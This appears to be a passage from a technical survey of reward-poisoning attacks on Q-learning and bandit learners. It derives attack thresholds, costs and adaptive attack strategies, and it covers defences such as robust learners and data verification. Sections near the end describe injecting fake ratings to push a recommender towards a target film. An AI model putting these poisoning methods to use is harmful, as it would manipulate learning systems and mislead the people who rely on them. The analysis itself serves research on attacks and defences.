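| Second | 0.539 | 0.247 | 0.292 | 0.0146 | 0.278 |
| Third | 0.710 | 0.385 | 0.325 | 0.0162 | 0.309 |
| Next to the goal | 0.900 | 0.539 | 0.361 | 0.0181 | 0.343 |

The left end has the smallest gap, 0.1385 before rounding, so Δ1 is 0.0069. Bumping the wall there is the easiest mistake to teach, so Δ1 and Δ2 are equal for Zhang and colleagues' target. They would differ for an attacker who wanted the learner to turn back just before the goal. With Δ = 0.01, that attacker would certainly fail, but the theorems would not guarantee that the learner learns the best policy.

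For the original target, it is unknown whether the learner is safe when the bound on each change is between 0.0069 and 0.132. Zhang and colleagues note that the best fixed edit works at some bound below Δ3, but they don't give that bound for the chain. The following calculation is not in their paper.

Huang and Zhu give the exact condition for a fixed edit to install a target: under the false rewards, no single departure from the target policy may pay. The attacker does best to raise the reward for bumping by δ and to lower each of the four rewards on the way to the goal by δ. Bumping forever is then worth (−0.1 + δ)/(1 − 0.9), or −1 + 10δ. Walking to the goal is worth 0.385 − 3.44δ, because the four discounted reductions add up to (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)δ. The edit succeeds when

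−1 + 10δ > 0.385 − 3.44δ,

which requires δ to be above about 0.103.

The construction behind Δ3 needs a larger allowance because it uses the full amount on only one reward. At the threshold, it adds 0.132 to the reward for bumping and subtracts 0.069 from the reward for moving right at the left end. It also adds 0.062 to the reward for moving left from the second state, only to keep that state's values the same. It does not change the last three rewards on the way to the goal.

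An adaptive attacker also needs a Δ of at least 0.103 in this chain, the same as for a fixed edit. Suppose that from some point on the learner always ranked bumping first at the left end. A bump leads back to the same state, so each update would pull the estimate for bumping towards −0.1 + δ plus 0.9 times itself. Since δ is at most Δ, the estimate could not stay above −1 + 10Δ. The low replay prevents the estimate for moving right from staying below 0.385 − 3.44Δ. Bumping can therefore remain first only if Δ is at least 0.103. Under the theorem's conditions, this settles the whole band for this chain. The true threshold is about fifteen times Δ2 and a little under four-fifths of Δ3.

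The chain is also a counterexample to a formula in the later literature. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give 2(Δ − Δ3)/(1 + γ) as the largest margin by which the attacker can put the target ahead. At Δ = 0.14, the formula gives 0.009, but raising the reward for bumping and lowering the rewards along the walk, each by 0.14, puts bumping ahead by about 0.4. Zhang and colleagues' construction does attain the formula's margin, so the formula is better read as a margin the attacker can be sure of achieving.

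### What happened in the simulations

Zhang and colleagues ran attacks on the chain with Δ set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. For each attack, they counted the rounds, out of 100,000, in which the learner's table disagreed with the target, and averaged the count over 1,000 runs. At Δ = 0.2, the fixed attack from their proof averaged 9,430 such rounds, in line with the theorem. At Δ = 0.1, which is below Δ3, every attack they tried still kept the count well under 100,000, so they concluded that the thresholds are not tight.

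The calculation above supports that conclusion for Δ3, but it puts 0.1 just below the true threshold, because at that size bumping forever is worth 0 and walking to the goal is still worth 0.041. If the attacks nevertheless worked, the runs must differ somehow from the theorem's assumptions.

There are at least two differences. The learner used a constant step size of 0.9, and the runs consisted of finite episodes. The step size alone should not matter, because the estimates settle anyway in a chain without randomness. The end of an episode might matter, because the update rule that Zhang and colleagues give for their adaptive attack counts no future value at an episode's last step. If time runs out just after the learner moves right from the left end, the learner treats that move as worth only −0.2, and a step size of 0.9 takes the estimate most of the way to that value in one update. The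 count also covers a limited number of rounds, so it could be low even if disagreements kept recurring, which their definition of feasibility does not allow.

Adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones at Δ = 0.1, which does fit the calculation, but they were far more efficient at larger values of Δ. In this chain, adapting to the learner makes an attack faster but does not lower the Δ at which it becomes possible.

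### Do wider gaps make a learner safer?

All three thresholds grow in proportion to a gap between good and bad actions, so Zhang and colleagues advise designers to choose rewards that widen the gap between the best action and the others. The benefit depends on how the designer widens it.

The learner's safety depends on the size of the gap relative to Δ, the largest change the attacker can make to a reward. Multiplying every reward by ten is the easiest way to make every gap and threshold ten times larger, but this helps only if Δ stays the same. Suppose the rewards are star ratings and the attacker can shift each rating by one star. If the system multiplies ratings by ten before passing them to the learner, the attacker's one star becomes ten points, and the learner is no safer.

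Reward shaping, the safest known way to redesign rewards without changing the best policy, does not help either. The standard form assigns a number φ to each state and adds γφ(next state) − φ(current state) to each reward. This lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's φ, so the gaps between actions do not change, and neither do Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3. In Ma and colleagues' two-state example, shaping lowers both action values by 10, so staying remains better by 1.

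Penalising a specific mistake more heavily does raise the threshold. If the penalty for bumping the wall in the chain were 0.6 instead of 0.1, the gap at the left end would rise from 0.139 to 0.639, and the exact threshold would rise from 0.103 to about 0.475. Δ1 would only double, to 0.0146, because the second state would then have the smallest gap. But the designer has to know in advance that bumping the wall is a mistake, and a designer who knew this about every action in every state would not need a learner.

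Making the learner less far-sighted can raise the guaranteed threshold Δ2, which contains the factor 1 − γ, while making the learner easier to attack. In the chain, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises Δ2 from 0.0069 to 0.0172 but lowers the exact threshold from 0.103 to about 0.035, because a learner that discounts the goal heavily gains less by walking to it. Δ2 is therefore a poor quantity to optimise.

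### Would a more robust learner help?

The thresholds above are for standard Q-learning and an attacker who may alter every reward slightly. Other researchers limit how many rewards the attacker can alter, but not how much each one changes. Maity and Mitra (2024) prove in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that corrupting even a small fraction of rewards in this way can cause arbitrarily large errors in standard Q-learning. A simple average shows why. If an attacker lowers one reward in a hundred by M, the average falls by M/100, and M has no limit.

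A better algorithm can limit the damage this attacker does. Maity and Mitra's learner keeps past rewards and uses them to form estimates that a few extreme values cannot shift much. Its guaranteed speed of learning is about the same as the best known for clean data, apart from an added error proportional to the corrupted fraction. Their algorithm updates every entry of the table at once. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) covers the more realistic case, in which the learner updates only the entry for the action it has just taken. In that case the added error grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid such a term.

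These methods depend on most rewards being genuine. An attacker with a per-step bound can alter all of them, and a fixed edit leaves no outliers to discard. The learner receives the same data that an unpoisoned environment with the edited rewards would produce. Any algorithm that reliably finds the best policy for the rewards it receives will find the attacker's policy once Δ is large enough for a fixed edit to work (above 0.103 in the chain). To resist, the learner would need knowledge of the true rewards from another source.

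## How does the learner's exploration decide how long an attack takes?

An attack that is certain to succeed eventually can still take longer than anyone will run the learner. Q-learning updates only the entry for the action just taken, so however large the attacker's changes are, the values at a state stay the same until the learner goes there. In the five-state chain, an attacker who wants the learner to bump the wall has to wait for it to reach the left end, while the reward at the goal teaches it to move the other way.

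### Waiting for the learner to arrive

Zhang and colleagues measure this wait by the covering time L, an upper bound on the number of steps the learner needs, from any starting point, to try every action in every state at least once. Under ε-greedy exploration, L can grow exponentially with the number of states, as it does in the chain.

The attacker's full target policy for the chain is to bump the wall at the left end and move right everywhere else. A fixed false reward function that makes this policy the best one therefore teaches the learner to move away from the left end, the one state the attacker needs it to visit. Once it has learned to move right, the learner moves left only by random choice, on a fraction ε/2 of its steps, or one in twenty when ε = 0.1.

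Suppose each episode starts next to the goal. The learner then takes an average of 20 steps to get one state further left and 420 to get two states further, because it usually walks back after the first move. Reaching the left end of the five-state chain, three states away, takes 8,040 steps. Each extra state multiplies the wait by about 19, so in a twelve-state chain the wait is about 7 trillion steps. These numbers come from solving a recursion in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. Their closed formula gives 442 steps for the five-state chain. The formula does not satisfy the recursion, though it grows at the same rate.

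How long the attacker must wait depends on what counts as success. A learner that starts next to the goal and follows the target policy never sees the left end, so an attacker who needed the target action only at visited states would have nothing to teach there. An attacker who cared only about the left end could also avoid the wait by using a fixed reward function that makes moving left the best action everywhere. By the method of the previous section, this requires reward changes of more than 0.173, compared with 0.103 for bumping alone.

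### From covering time to a bound on the attack

For a fixed attack with Δ above Δ3, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds in which the learner's table disagrees with the target is at most a constant times L⁵. The fifth power comes from a convergence rate that Even-Dar and Mansour proved in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003). If the step sizes shrink like 1/t^ω, with ω between ½ and 1, the time Q-learning needs to come within a fixed distance of its final values grows like

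L^(3 + 1/ω) + L^(1/(1 − ω)).

When ω is close to ½, the two powers of L are 5 and 2, so L⁵ dominates. The previous section estimated the chance that the table is still far off as e^(−c√t). Here c is proportional to L^(−5/2), so the total is of order L⁵. Zhang and colleagues chose ω near ½ to keep the proof simple; at ω = 0.77, both powers are about 4.3. The proof does not cover step sizes of 1/t, for which Even-Dar and Mansour show that learning time can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ).

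The bound is extremely loose. In the five-state chain, L is at least 8,040, so L⁵ is at least about 3 × 10¹⁹. In the simulations, the fixed attack averaged only 9,430 rounds of disagreement, not much more than the learner needs to reach the left end once. The theorem does not cover the simulated learner's constant step size, but the comparison suggests that most of those rounds were spent waiting for the learner to reach the left end.

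Later work on Q-learning has lowered the power of L in the bound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, prove a bound proportional to L for a learner that uses a suitable constant step size and chooses its actions by a fixed rule. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces L with how often the learner tries its least-tried state–action pair and how soon its position stops depending on where it started. Neither result makes a fixed attack fast in the chain, because the learner still has to reach the left end.

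### Steering the learner to one state at a time

An adaptive attacker doesn't have to wait for exploration to bring the learner to a target state. It can see the learner's table, so it can temporarily train the learner to move towards that state and replace this behaviour afterwards. In the five-state chain, a learner that prefers left in every state takes 3.3 steps on average to get from the state next to the goal to the left end, instead of 8,040.

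Zhang and colleagues build their Fast Adaptive Attack on this idea. The attack handles one target state at a time, starting with the one farthest from where episodes begin. For each, the attacker works out a temporary policy that takes the quickest route to that state and then the target action there. Each time the learner acts, the attacker changes the reward just enough for the temporary policy's action to rank first. Once the learner adopts the target action at a state, every later temporary policy includes that action, so the attacker never undoes earlier work.

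The order in which the attacker teaches the target states matters. Suppose the attacker first taught the learner to move right in the second state of the chain. The learner would then turn back there each time the attacker tried to steer it to the left end, and without random exploration it would never reach that end. Starting with the farthest state avoids this, because the learner then doesn't have to pass through finished states to reach the remaining ones.

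### The guarantee for the adaptive attack

For k target states and episodes of at most H steps, Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5 bounds the expected number of rounds of disagreement by

k|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + [|A|/(1 − ε)] · (|A|/ε)^k · D_ε.

Both parts contain |A|/(1 − ε), which bounds the expected number of visits the attacker needs to make the desired action the highest-valued one at a state. When the learner takes a wrong action, the attacker lowers that action's value below the desired action's, and when the learner takes the desired action, the attacker raises its value above all the others. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2.2 visits.

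The part with H counts the episodes in which the learner leaves the route. The attacker may have to teach the right move at up to |S| states before the learner can follow the route to a target state. Each teaching visit may waste a whole episode, and the attacker may have to build a new route for each of the k targets.

The part with D_ε counts travelling time. D_ε is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, for a learner that takes the quickest route except when it acts at random. The factor (|A|/ε)^k accounts for finished target states that lie on the way to later ones. At such a state, the target action the learner has learned may lead it in the wrong direction until a random choice picks the action that leads on, which has probability ε/|A|. Each finished state can therefore multiply the travelling time by |A|/ε.

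With two actions and ε = 0.1, |A|/ε is 20, so the factor is 20 for one target state, 8,000 for three and 3.2 million for five.

Zhang and colleagues therefore claim a fast attack only for targets that cover few states. Their Corollary 6 applies to grid worlds in which the episode length grows no faster than the number of states. In these worlds D_ε grows at most like |S|², and the bound is polynomial in |S| if k is at most of order log |S|. For example, if |A|/ε = 20 and k is the natural logarithm of |S|, the factor is roughly |S|³. If the attacker has a preference in every state, k equals |S| and the bound is exponential again.

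The theorem also requires a larger per-step bound, Δ4, so that the limit on each change never restricts the attacker. Zhang and colleagues give no formula for Δ4, but found by simulation that it is 1 in the chain, more than seven times Δ3. The attacker needs such large changes because it changes a ranking in a single update. If the ordinary update would leave the desired action's estimated value x below the highest, the attacker has to raise the reward by x divided by the step size, which is 1.1x for a step size of 0.9 and 10x for a step size of 0.1. Δ4 therefore depends on the learner's step size and current estimates, while Δ1 to Δ3 depend only on the environment, the discount factor and the target.

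### How long the attacks took in simulations

In the simulations from the previous section (100,000 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs), the learner starts with a table of zeros and uses ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

| Attack | Δ | Mean rounds of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack from the proof | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Best adaptive attack found | 1 | 13 |

The larger Δ alone does not explain the difference, because the best fixed attacks improved only slightly as Δ rose from 0.1 to 1 and remained slow.

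To find the best adaptive attack, Zhang and colleagues treated the attacker's task as a reinforcement learning problem. A deep learning algorithm called TD3 took the victim's table as input and chose each change to the rewards. Starting from scratch, TD3 never installed all the target actions in any of four test settings, probably because its random trials seldom brought the victim to remote states. TD3 produced the attack that took 13 rounds when it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned corrections to it. The 13 rounds don't include training, which ran for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

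Adaptive attacks had no advantage at Δ = 0.1, probably because steering the learner requires larger reward changes than teaching it the final lesson. The attacker needs changes of more than 0.173 to keep the learner moving left from the state next to the goal.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the chain, using 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states with Δ = 2. The best fixed attack took roughly exponentially longer as the number of states grew, while the time for the adaptive attacks grew linearly. The full target policy specifies an action at every state before the goal, so k grows with the chain, and Theorem 5 guarantees only exponential time. The adaptive attacks were much faster than this guarantee.

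On a grid of 100 cells, the results depended on how the target states were arranged. In one arrangement, the farthest target state was the start of a path through all the others, so a learner that reached it then visited the rest by following the target actions. In the other, the farthest state was in the middle of the path, and the Fast Adaptive Attack took about 1,000 steps, while the version improved by TD3 took about 500. Dealing with the farthest state first is therefore not always quickest.

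The evidence for learners that use neural networks is experimental. Zhang and colleagues attacked a trained network that balances a pole on a cart, aiming to make it perform as badly as possible. Their adaptive attack ruined its performance much faster than an attack that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) also adapts the timing of the attack. Its attacker can poison only a limited number of training rounds, and picks those in which a small change to the data would alter the learner's policy most.

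### Does exploration help the attacker?

Against a fixed attack, more exploration shortens the wait but causes more off-target steps afterwards. The table below shows both effects in the five-state chain, calculated with the same recursion as before. The last column assumes that the learner has already adopted the full target policy.

| Exploration rate ε | Mean steps to first reach the left end | Off-target steps per 100,000 |
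|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64,080 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 8,040 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,020 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 25,000 |

Zhang and colleagues' counts, such as the 13 rounds for the best attack, leave out these random slips.

Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, prove a similar trade-off for a learner that mixes random actions with a smoothed preference for actions with high estimates. A fixed attack only changes the learner's environment, so their result still applies. The learner's initial error shrinks at a rate proportional to (ε/|A|)^r, where r is roughly the number of moves needed to connect any two states. With ε = 0.1, two actions and three moves, this factor is 1/8,000, in line with the wait of 8,040 steps. Their bound on how far the learner's behaviour remains from the best policy also contains a term that grows with ε and does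 not shrink over time. Nanda and Chen knew of no such analysis for plain ε-greedy Q-learning.

Exploration also seems to help an adaptive attacker under Theorem 5, since |A|/ε grows without limit as ε approaches zero. But Zhang and colleagues point out that their proof allows any order of target states, including orders in which the learner can get past a finished state only by chance.

A follow-up removes this factor. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, study a teacher who sees the learner's table and controls only the rewards, which may be of any size. Their teacher orders the states so that no later route passes through a finished one. The expected number of steps until the learner first holds the target policy is then at most of the order of

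|S||A|H · [1/(p_min(1 − ε))]^D.

Here ε is the probability of taking any action other than the top-ranked one, D is the number of moves needed to reach the most remote state, and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. The bound is lowest at ε = 0, so random exploration only slows this teacher down.

There is also a nearly matching lower bound, proved using an environment with a corridor of D states. At each state, only one action leads onwards, and any other sends the learner to a dead end for the rest of the episode. With ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 3 attempts on average to get through a 10-state corridor and 194 for a 50-state one. If the correct action also works only half the time, the 10-state corridor takes about 1,000 times as many attempts.

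No choice of rewards can avoid these failed attempts, so adaptive attacks can take exponential time too. Adaptive attacks are fast in a chain or an open grid because the learner can undo a wrong move in a step or two. The attacker's advantage from seeing the table therefore depends on how many steps the learner needs to undo a wrong move.

A learner can also reduce its exploration over time, which makes random slips rarer but can leave a fixed attack unfinished. Suppose ε falls as 1/t, and by step 100 the learner in the chain is moving right. It then needs three random left moves in a row to reach the left end. The chance that such a run starts at step t is about 1/(8t³), and from step 100 onwards these chances add up to about one in 160,000. If a fixed attack has not brought the learner to the left end by then, the learner will almost certainly never learn to bump the wall.

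## What must an attacker spend in total when there is only one state?

In a bandit, the learner never has to reach the state the attacker cares about, so an attack can take effect almost at once, but the attacker then has to maintain it. Each time the learner returns to a better action, it receives a genuine reward that counteracts the attack unless the attacker changes it, which adds to the total cost. That total therefore depends on how often the learner's exploration rule makes it return to better actions, and on whether the attacker can make those returns rarer.

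Jun and colleagues published the first attacks on ε-greedy and UCB learners. In one simulation, a UCB learner chose between two actions for 10⁷ rounds. It took the worse action 156 times without an attack and in all but 2 rounds under attack. They proved that an attack can succeed with total contamination that grows no faster than log T, where T is the number of rounds. They left open the smallest total contamination an attack needs, and what happens when rewards must stay within a range.

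With one state, the gap g is the best action's mean reward minus the target action's. σ still measures the noise in the rewards, K is the number of actions, and logarithms are natural.

### Exploration that the attacker cannot influence

An ε-greedy learner tries some actions at random, regardless of the rewards it has seen. If it tries the best action n times, the average of those n rewards must fall by g before the target looks equally good to the learner. The attacker therefore has to remove about ng from their sum, either all at once or over several trials.

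A common schedule sets ε to cK/t at round t, where c is a constant. Each action then gets a random trial with probability c/t, which adds up to about c log T trials over T rounds. With c = 1 and g = 0.5, the learner tries the best action about 14 times in its first million rounds, and the attack costs about 7. Making the run ten times longer adds about 2.3 trials and 1.15 to the cost.

Jun and colleagues' attack achieves this rate without knowing the mean rewards or the exploration schedule. The attacker estimates the means from the rewards it intercepts and lowers the other actions' averages slightly more than these estimates require, to allow for error. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, the learner took the target action 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without the attack.

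No attacker can succeed by spending much less. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) shows that when there are two actions and the attacker spends at most cg log T/6, then with probability 0.8 the learner takes the better action in more than a quarter of the rounds.

If ε stays fixed, the random trials never become rarer, so the cost grows linearly with T, as in the earlier two-action example. Zuo proposes fixed exploration as a defence for this reason. If the total contamination is o(T), genuine rewards eventually dilute it and the learner identifies the best action. The learner can then collect any chosen share of the maximum reward below 100 per cent, apart from a loss of o(T). However, fixed exploration causes regret even without an attack.

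A no-regret learner cannot have this protection. Zuo cites a proof that if a learner's regret without an attack is R(T), an attacker can raise it to order T with contamination of order R(T).

### Exploration that the attacker can switch off

At round t, the UCB rule adds a bonus of 3σ√(log t/n) to the average reward of an action that has been tried n times. A low average delays the next try, so the attacker can keep the learner away from an action by lowering the rewards it observes for that action.

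Suppose the attacker knows T and lets the learner try the better action n times. To stop it returning before round T, the attacker has to put that action's average below the target's by the size of the final bonus, 3σ√(log T/n). The target's own bonus is negligible, because the learner takes the target so often. The total cost is about

n · [g + 3σ√(log T/n)] = ng + 3σ√(n log T).

Both terms grow with n, so the attack with the lowest total cost makes one large cut after a single try. With g = 1, σ = 0.1 and ten million rounds, its cost is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. If the attacker gives the target a lead of only 0.1, the learner keeps returning until the bonus has shrunk to 0.1, which takes 9 log T tries, or about 145. At a cost of 1.1 per try, the total is about 160.

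Jun and colleagues proved both rates for the total change an attacker makes to the rewards. With a lead of about σ, the total is of order log T, and the attack works for a run of any length. Raising the lead to about σ√log T reduces the total to order √log T, but the attacker has to know T in advance. In their run with only two misses, the first cuts were large enough to make the target look best for a very long time.

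Zuo showed that an attacker can nearly match the lower rate without knowing T, by widening the target action's lead over another action each time the learner tries that other action. After the nth try, the lead is 3σeⁿ plus an allowance for estimation error. The exploration bonus grows only like √log t, so each widening keeps the learner away for far longer than the last. By round T, the learner has tried each non-target action at most ½ log log T times, rounded up, which is 2 tries in ten million rounds and 3 in 10¹⁰⁰.

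The saving is large in simulations too. Zuo simulated a learner with two actions for a million rounds, with both the gap and σ equal to 1. The new attack cost 15.9, compared with 241.7 for Jun and colleagues' attack. With a gap of 2 and σ = 0.1, the costs were 3.6 and 247.3. The higher figures are about what a fixed lead of σ would cost. In the first case, the learner would return to the other action up to 9 log T, or 124, times, at a cost of 2 each time.

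Thompson sampling, another widely used rule, is vulnerable in the same way. In each round it draws a random value for each action from a bell curve centred on the action's average, and takes the action with the highest draw. In the version Zuo studies, the curve's width after n tries is 1/√n, which shrinks at the same rate as the UCB bonus. The attack's total cost is again of order √log T.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives an attack that doesn't require knowing the learner's algorithm. Whenever the learner takes a non-target action, the attacker lowers the reward by a cautious estimate of that action's advantage over the target. This works against every learner whose regret is of order log T, and the total change to the rewards is also of order log T. In simulations, that total was slightly larger than under Jun and colleagues' attack when the learner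 was ε-greedy, and much larger when it was UCB. The attacker must be able to lower one action's reward without affecting the others, which is not always possible in linear bandits, where actions share features.

### The least an attacker can spend against UCB

Zuo's lower bound comes from looking at the last round in which the learner takes the target. Call the better action A, the target B, and that round t. If the attack succeeds, t is close to T and the learner has tried A only n times, far fewer than B. Because the learner chose B at round t, B's average plus its bonus was at least as high as A's:

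average of B + 3σ√(log t/(t − n)) ≥ average of A + 3σ√(log t/n).

Suppose the attacker has spent a on A's rewards and b on B's. The first sum can have lowered A's average by at most a/n. The second can have raised B's average by at most b/(t − n), which is less than b/n. Without an attack, A's average would be higher by g, apart from chance errors, so

(a + b)/n ≥ g + 3σ√(log t/n) − B's bonus − chance errors.

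B's bonus is tiny. The chance errors are probably smaller than A's bonus, because UCB's designers made the bonus large enough to cover them. The proof in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, shows that at least 0.5σ√(log t/n) remains after subtracting both. Multiplying by n gives

a + b ≥ ng + 0.5σ√(n log t) ≥ g + 0.5σ√log t,

since n is at least 1. This is the attacker's own cost formula with a smaller constant.

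The final version proves that an attacker who spends less than about g + 0.22σ√log T fails with probability 0.9, where failure means that the learner takes the better action in more than one round in 26. The theorem covers UCB with this bonus, two actions and normally distributed rewards. It applies even to an attacker who knows T, but not to one who needs the target action in only half the rounds. Zuo proves a similar bound for Thompson sampling: if the attacker spends no more than g + 0.1√log T, then with probability 0.81 the learner takes the better action in more than a tenth of the rounds.

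The upper and lower bounds for two actions therefore differ only by a constant factor if the attacker knows T. Otherwise they differ by a further factor of order log log T, which Zuo suggests comes from not knowing when the run will end.

### When rewards must stay in their normal range

The single large cut gives the learner a reward that no real environment would produce. In the earlier example, the rewards are 1 for A and 0.5 for the target B. If the learner uses the usual UCB bonus for rewards between 0 and 1, √(8 log t/n), the attacker has to lower A's reward by 11, to −10, to keep the learner from choosing A for a million rounds with one cut.

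If every poisoned reward must lie between 0 and 1, A's average can't fall below 0, and B's lead can't exceed 0.5 unless the attacker also spends to raise B's rewards at nearly every step. A's bonus shrinks to 0.5 only after 8 log T/0.25, or about 442, tries of A. The attacker must spend 1 on each try, for a total of about 442 instead of 11. Cutting the reward by less at each try would not help, because the learner would then return to A more often.

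Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, prove that an attacker must contaminate rewards repeatedly. For large enough t, UCB tries every action at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards between 0 and 1 it receives. With two actions, this holds from about round 13,000. An attacker whose total contamination over T rounds grows more slowly than log T can therefore shift the best action's average reward only by an amount that shrinks to zero.

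The paper's lower bound concerns UCB's regret, which remains o(T) if the total contamination is at most (log T)^(1−x) for some fixed x above 0. An attacker who installs a worse action as the target makes regret grow in proportion to T, so the bound applies to that attacker too. The paper describes the result as a lower bound of order log T, but the theorem only rules out powers of log T below the first, not a total such as log T/log log T. It also covers only UCB, so another learner with equally low regret might take less contamination to attack.

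The matching attack changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner takes a non-target action. Against any learner with the standard regret bound of order log T, its expected cost is at most of order (K − 1) log T/μ², where μ is the target's mean reward. The upper and lower bounds for attacking UCB therefore grow at the same rate, so the cost is Θ(log T). Rangi and colleagues also show that a defender can restore regret of order log T by checking the true values of order log T of the rewards, however much the attacker spends.

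The factor μ² becomes important when the target is nearly worthless. With μ = 0.01 in the example above, B's lead could never exceed 0.01. The learner would have to try A about 1.1 million times before the bonus became that small, so a run of a million rounds would end first.

### When the target is close to the worst possible reward

An attacker with such a target must also raise the target's rewards, and at nearly every step. Attackers normally avoid this spending by leaving the target's reward unchanged. A larger increase means spending more at each of those steps, but it gives the learner less reason to try other actions.

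Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, bound the attacker's total cost against learners that assume only that rewards lie in a fixed range. Suppose the learner's regret over T steps is at most of order T^α, with α between ½ and 1. The attacker gives every non-target action the worst possible reward and keeps the target action's reward at least d higher. Each off-target step then adds at least d to the learner's regret, so there are at most about T^α/d such steps, and each costs the attacker at most 1. Raising the target's reward costs up to dT in total. These two bounds are equal when d = T^((α−1)/2), which gives a total cost of at most order T^((1+α)/2).

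For Exp3, a standard algorithm of this kind, α is ½. Ignoring constants, the attack cost is T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million rounds. If the target's reward is always better than the worst value by at least a fixed amount, the cost falls to T^(1/2), or 1,000. Ma and Zhou prove that their attack has the best possible rate among attacks that do not use knowledge of the learner's algorithm, but an attack designed for one algorithm might have a lower cost.

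### Fake records injected during learning

The attacker that Zeng and colleagues studied in 2025 adds fake reviews while the learner is running. For each competitor of the target, the attacker waits until the learner has tried it a set number of times, of order log T, and then adds enough reviews with the lowest possible rating to pull its average down. The competitor's bonus is already small by then, so the learner never tries it again. The attack needs on the order of log T fake reviews per competitor, provided the target's mean is clearly above the lowest reward allowed.

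A test of the attack used ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with the least popular film as the target. In a run of a million records, the learner chose that film 99.68 per cent of the time. When the same number of fake records were injected at random times, it chose the film 0.02 per cent of the time.

The theorem's condition is much stricter than this success suggests. With that experiment's settings, it would require the target's mean to be more than 5 above the floor, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough, and it has to hold only when the attacker injects the records. By then the learner's estimate of the target's mean is more precise, so the margin can be much smaller.

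The attack also assumes that genuine ratings arrive only for films the learner recommends. If people rate other films unprompted, their ratings dilute the fake ones. If such ratings arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may need a number of fake records proportional to T.

### Fake records injected before deployment

Many systems start with a log of past data. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, consider an attacker who can add fake records to this log but can do nothing after deployment. Each fake reward must lie in the normal range, and the cost is the number of fake records. The attacker wants a UCB learner to choose the target in every round after deployment.

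Suppose first that the target's true mean is almost at the floor. The attacker has to keep the target's average some amount ρ above the floor until the end of the run, and keep every competitor's average plus bonus below the target's.

To keep the target's average reward high, the attacker adds records with the highest possible reward. Let R be the width of the reward range. Measured above the lowest possible reward, each added record contributes R to the target's total, while the nearly T genuine rewards contribute almost nothing. Keeping the target's average at ρ above the lowest possible reward after T rounds therefore takes about Tρ/R added records.

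To hold a competitor down, the attacker adds records with the lowest possible reward. Even if the competitor's average falls to the floor, its bonus, 3σ√(log T/n), must be no larger than ρ. This requires n = 9σ² log T/ρ² records for each of the K − 1 competitors. The total is

cost(ρ) = Tρ/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T/ρ².

The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero:

T/R = 18σ²(K − 1) log T/ρ³, so ρ = [18Rσ²(K − 1) log T/T]^(1/3).

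Multiplying the first equation by ρ gives Tρ/R = 2 · 9σ²(K − 1) log T/ρ². At the best height, the attacker therefore spends twice as much on promoting the target as on suppressing all its competitors together, which is two thirds of the total. Substituting ρ back in gives a total cost of

3 · [9σ²(K − 1)T² log T/(4R²)]^(1/3),

which is Θ(T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3)).

With ten actions, σ = 0.5, rewards between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, ρ is about 0.082. The attacker needs about 82,000 favourable records for the target and 41,000 unfavourable ones for the nine competitors combined, or about one record for every eight rounds. Over a billion rounds, the total rises to about 14 million, or 1.4 per cent of the rounds.

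If the target's true mean is 0.5, genuine rewards keep its average high and the attacker barely has to promote it. Setting ρ to 0.5 leaves only the second term, about 1,120 records. In general, when the mean is a fixed distance above the floor, the cost is Θ(K log T). The cost switches from one regime to the other when that distance is around (K log T/T)^(1/3), or 0.05 in this example.

The lower bound reverses the argument. In the last round, the learner takes the target, whose average plus bonus is some height ρ above the floor. No competitor's average can be below the floor, so each competitor's bonus must be at most ρ, which requires a minimum number of records. The target also needs a minimum number of records, because genuine rewards near the floor cannot hold it at height ρ. Choosing ρ to minimise the sum gives the same total as before.

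The proof covers UCB learners that start with only a few genuine records per action, and attacks that succeed in every round with high probability. It also shows that any attack close to the least cost must place about two thirds of its records on the target. If the attacker tolerates a number of off-target steps up to the same order as the number of records, at least a fixed share of the records must still go to the target.

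This result matches real rating manipulation better than earlier attacks that only suppress competitors. Zeng and colleagues cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews.

Their own test used the film *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669 in MovieLens, a mean of 0.016. With ten films, the learner chose *Glitter* in every round after deployment, in every repeat. Under a comparison attack that changes every competitor's reward to zero during learning, the learner chose other films nearly half the time, even in a run of a million rounds. This is because *Glitter*'s lead was only 0.016, so by a rough calculation the learner would need about 115,000 tries of each competitor before that competitor's bonus became small enough.

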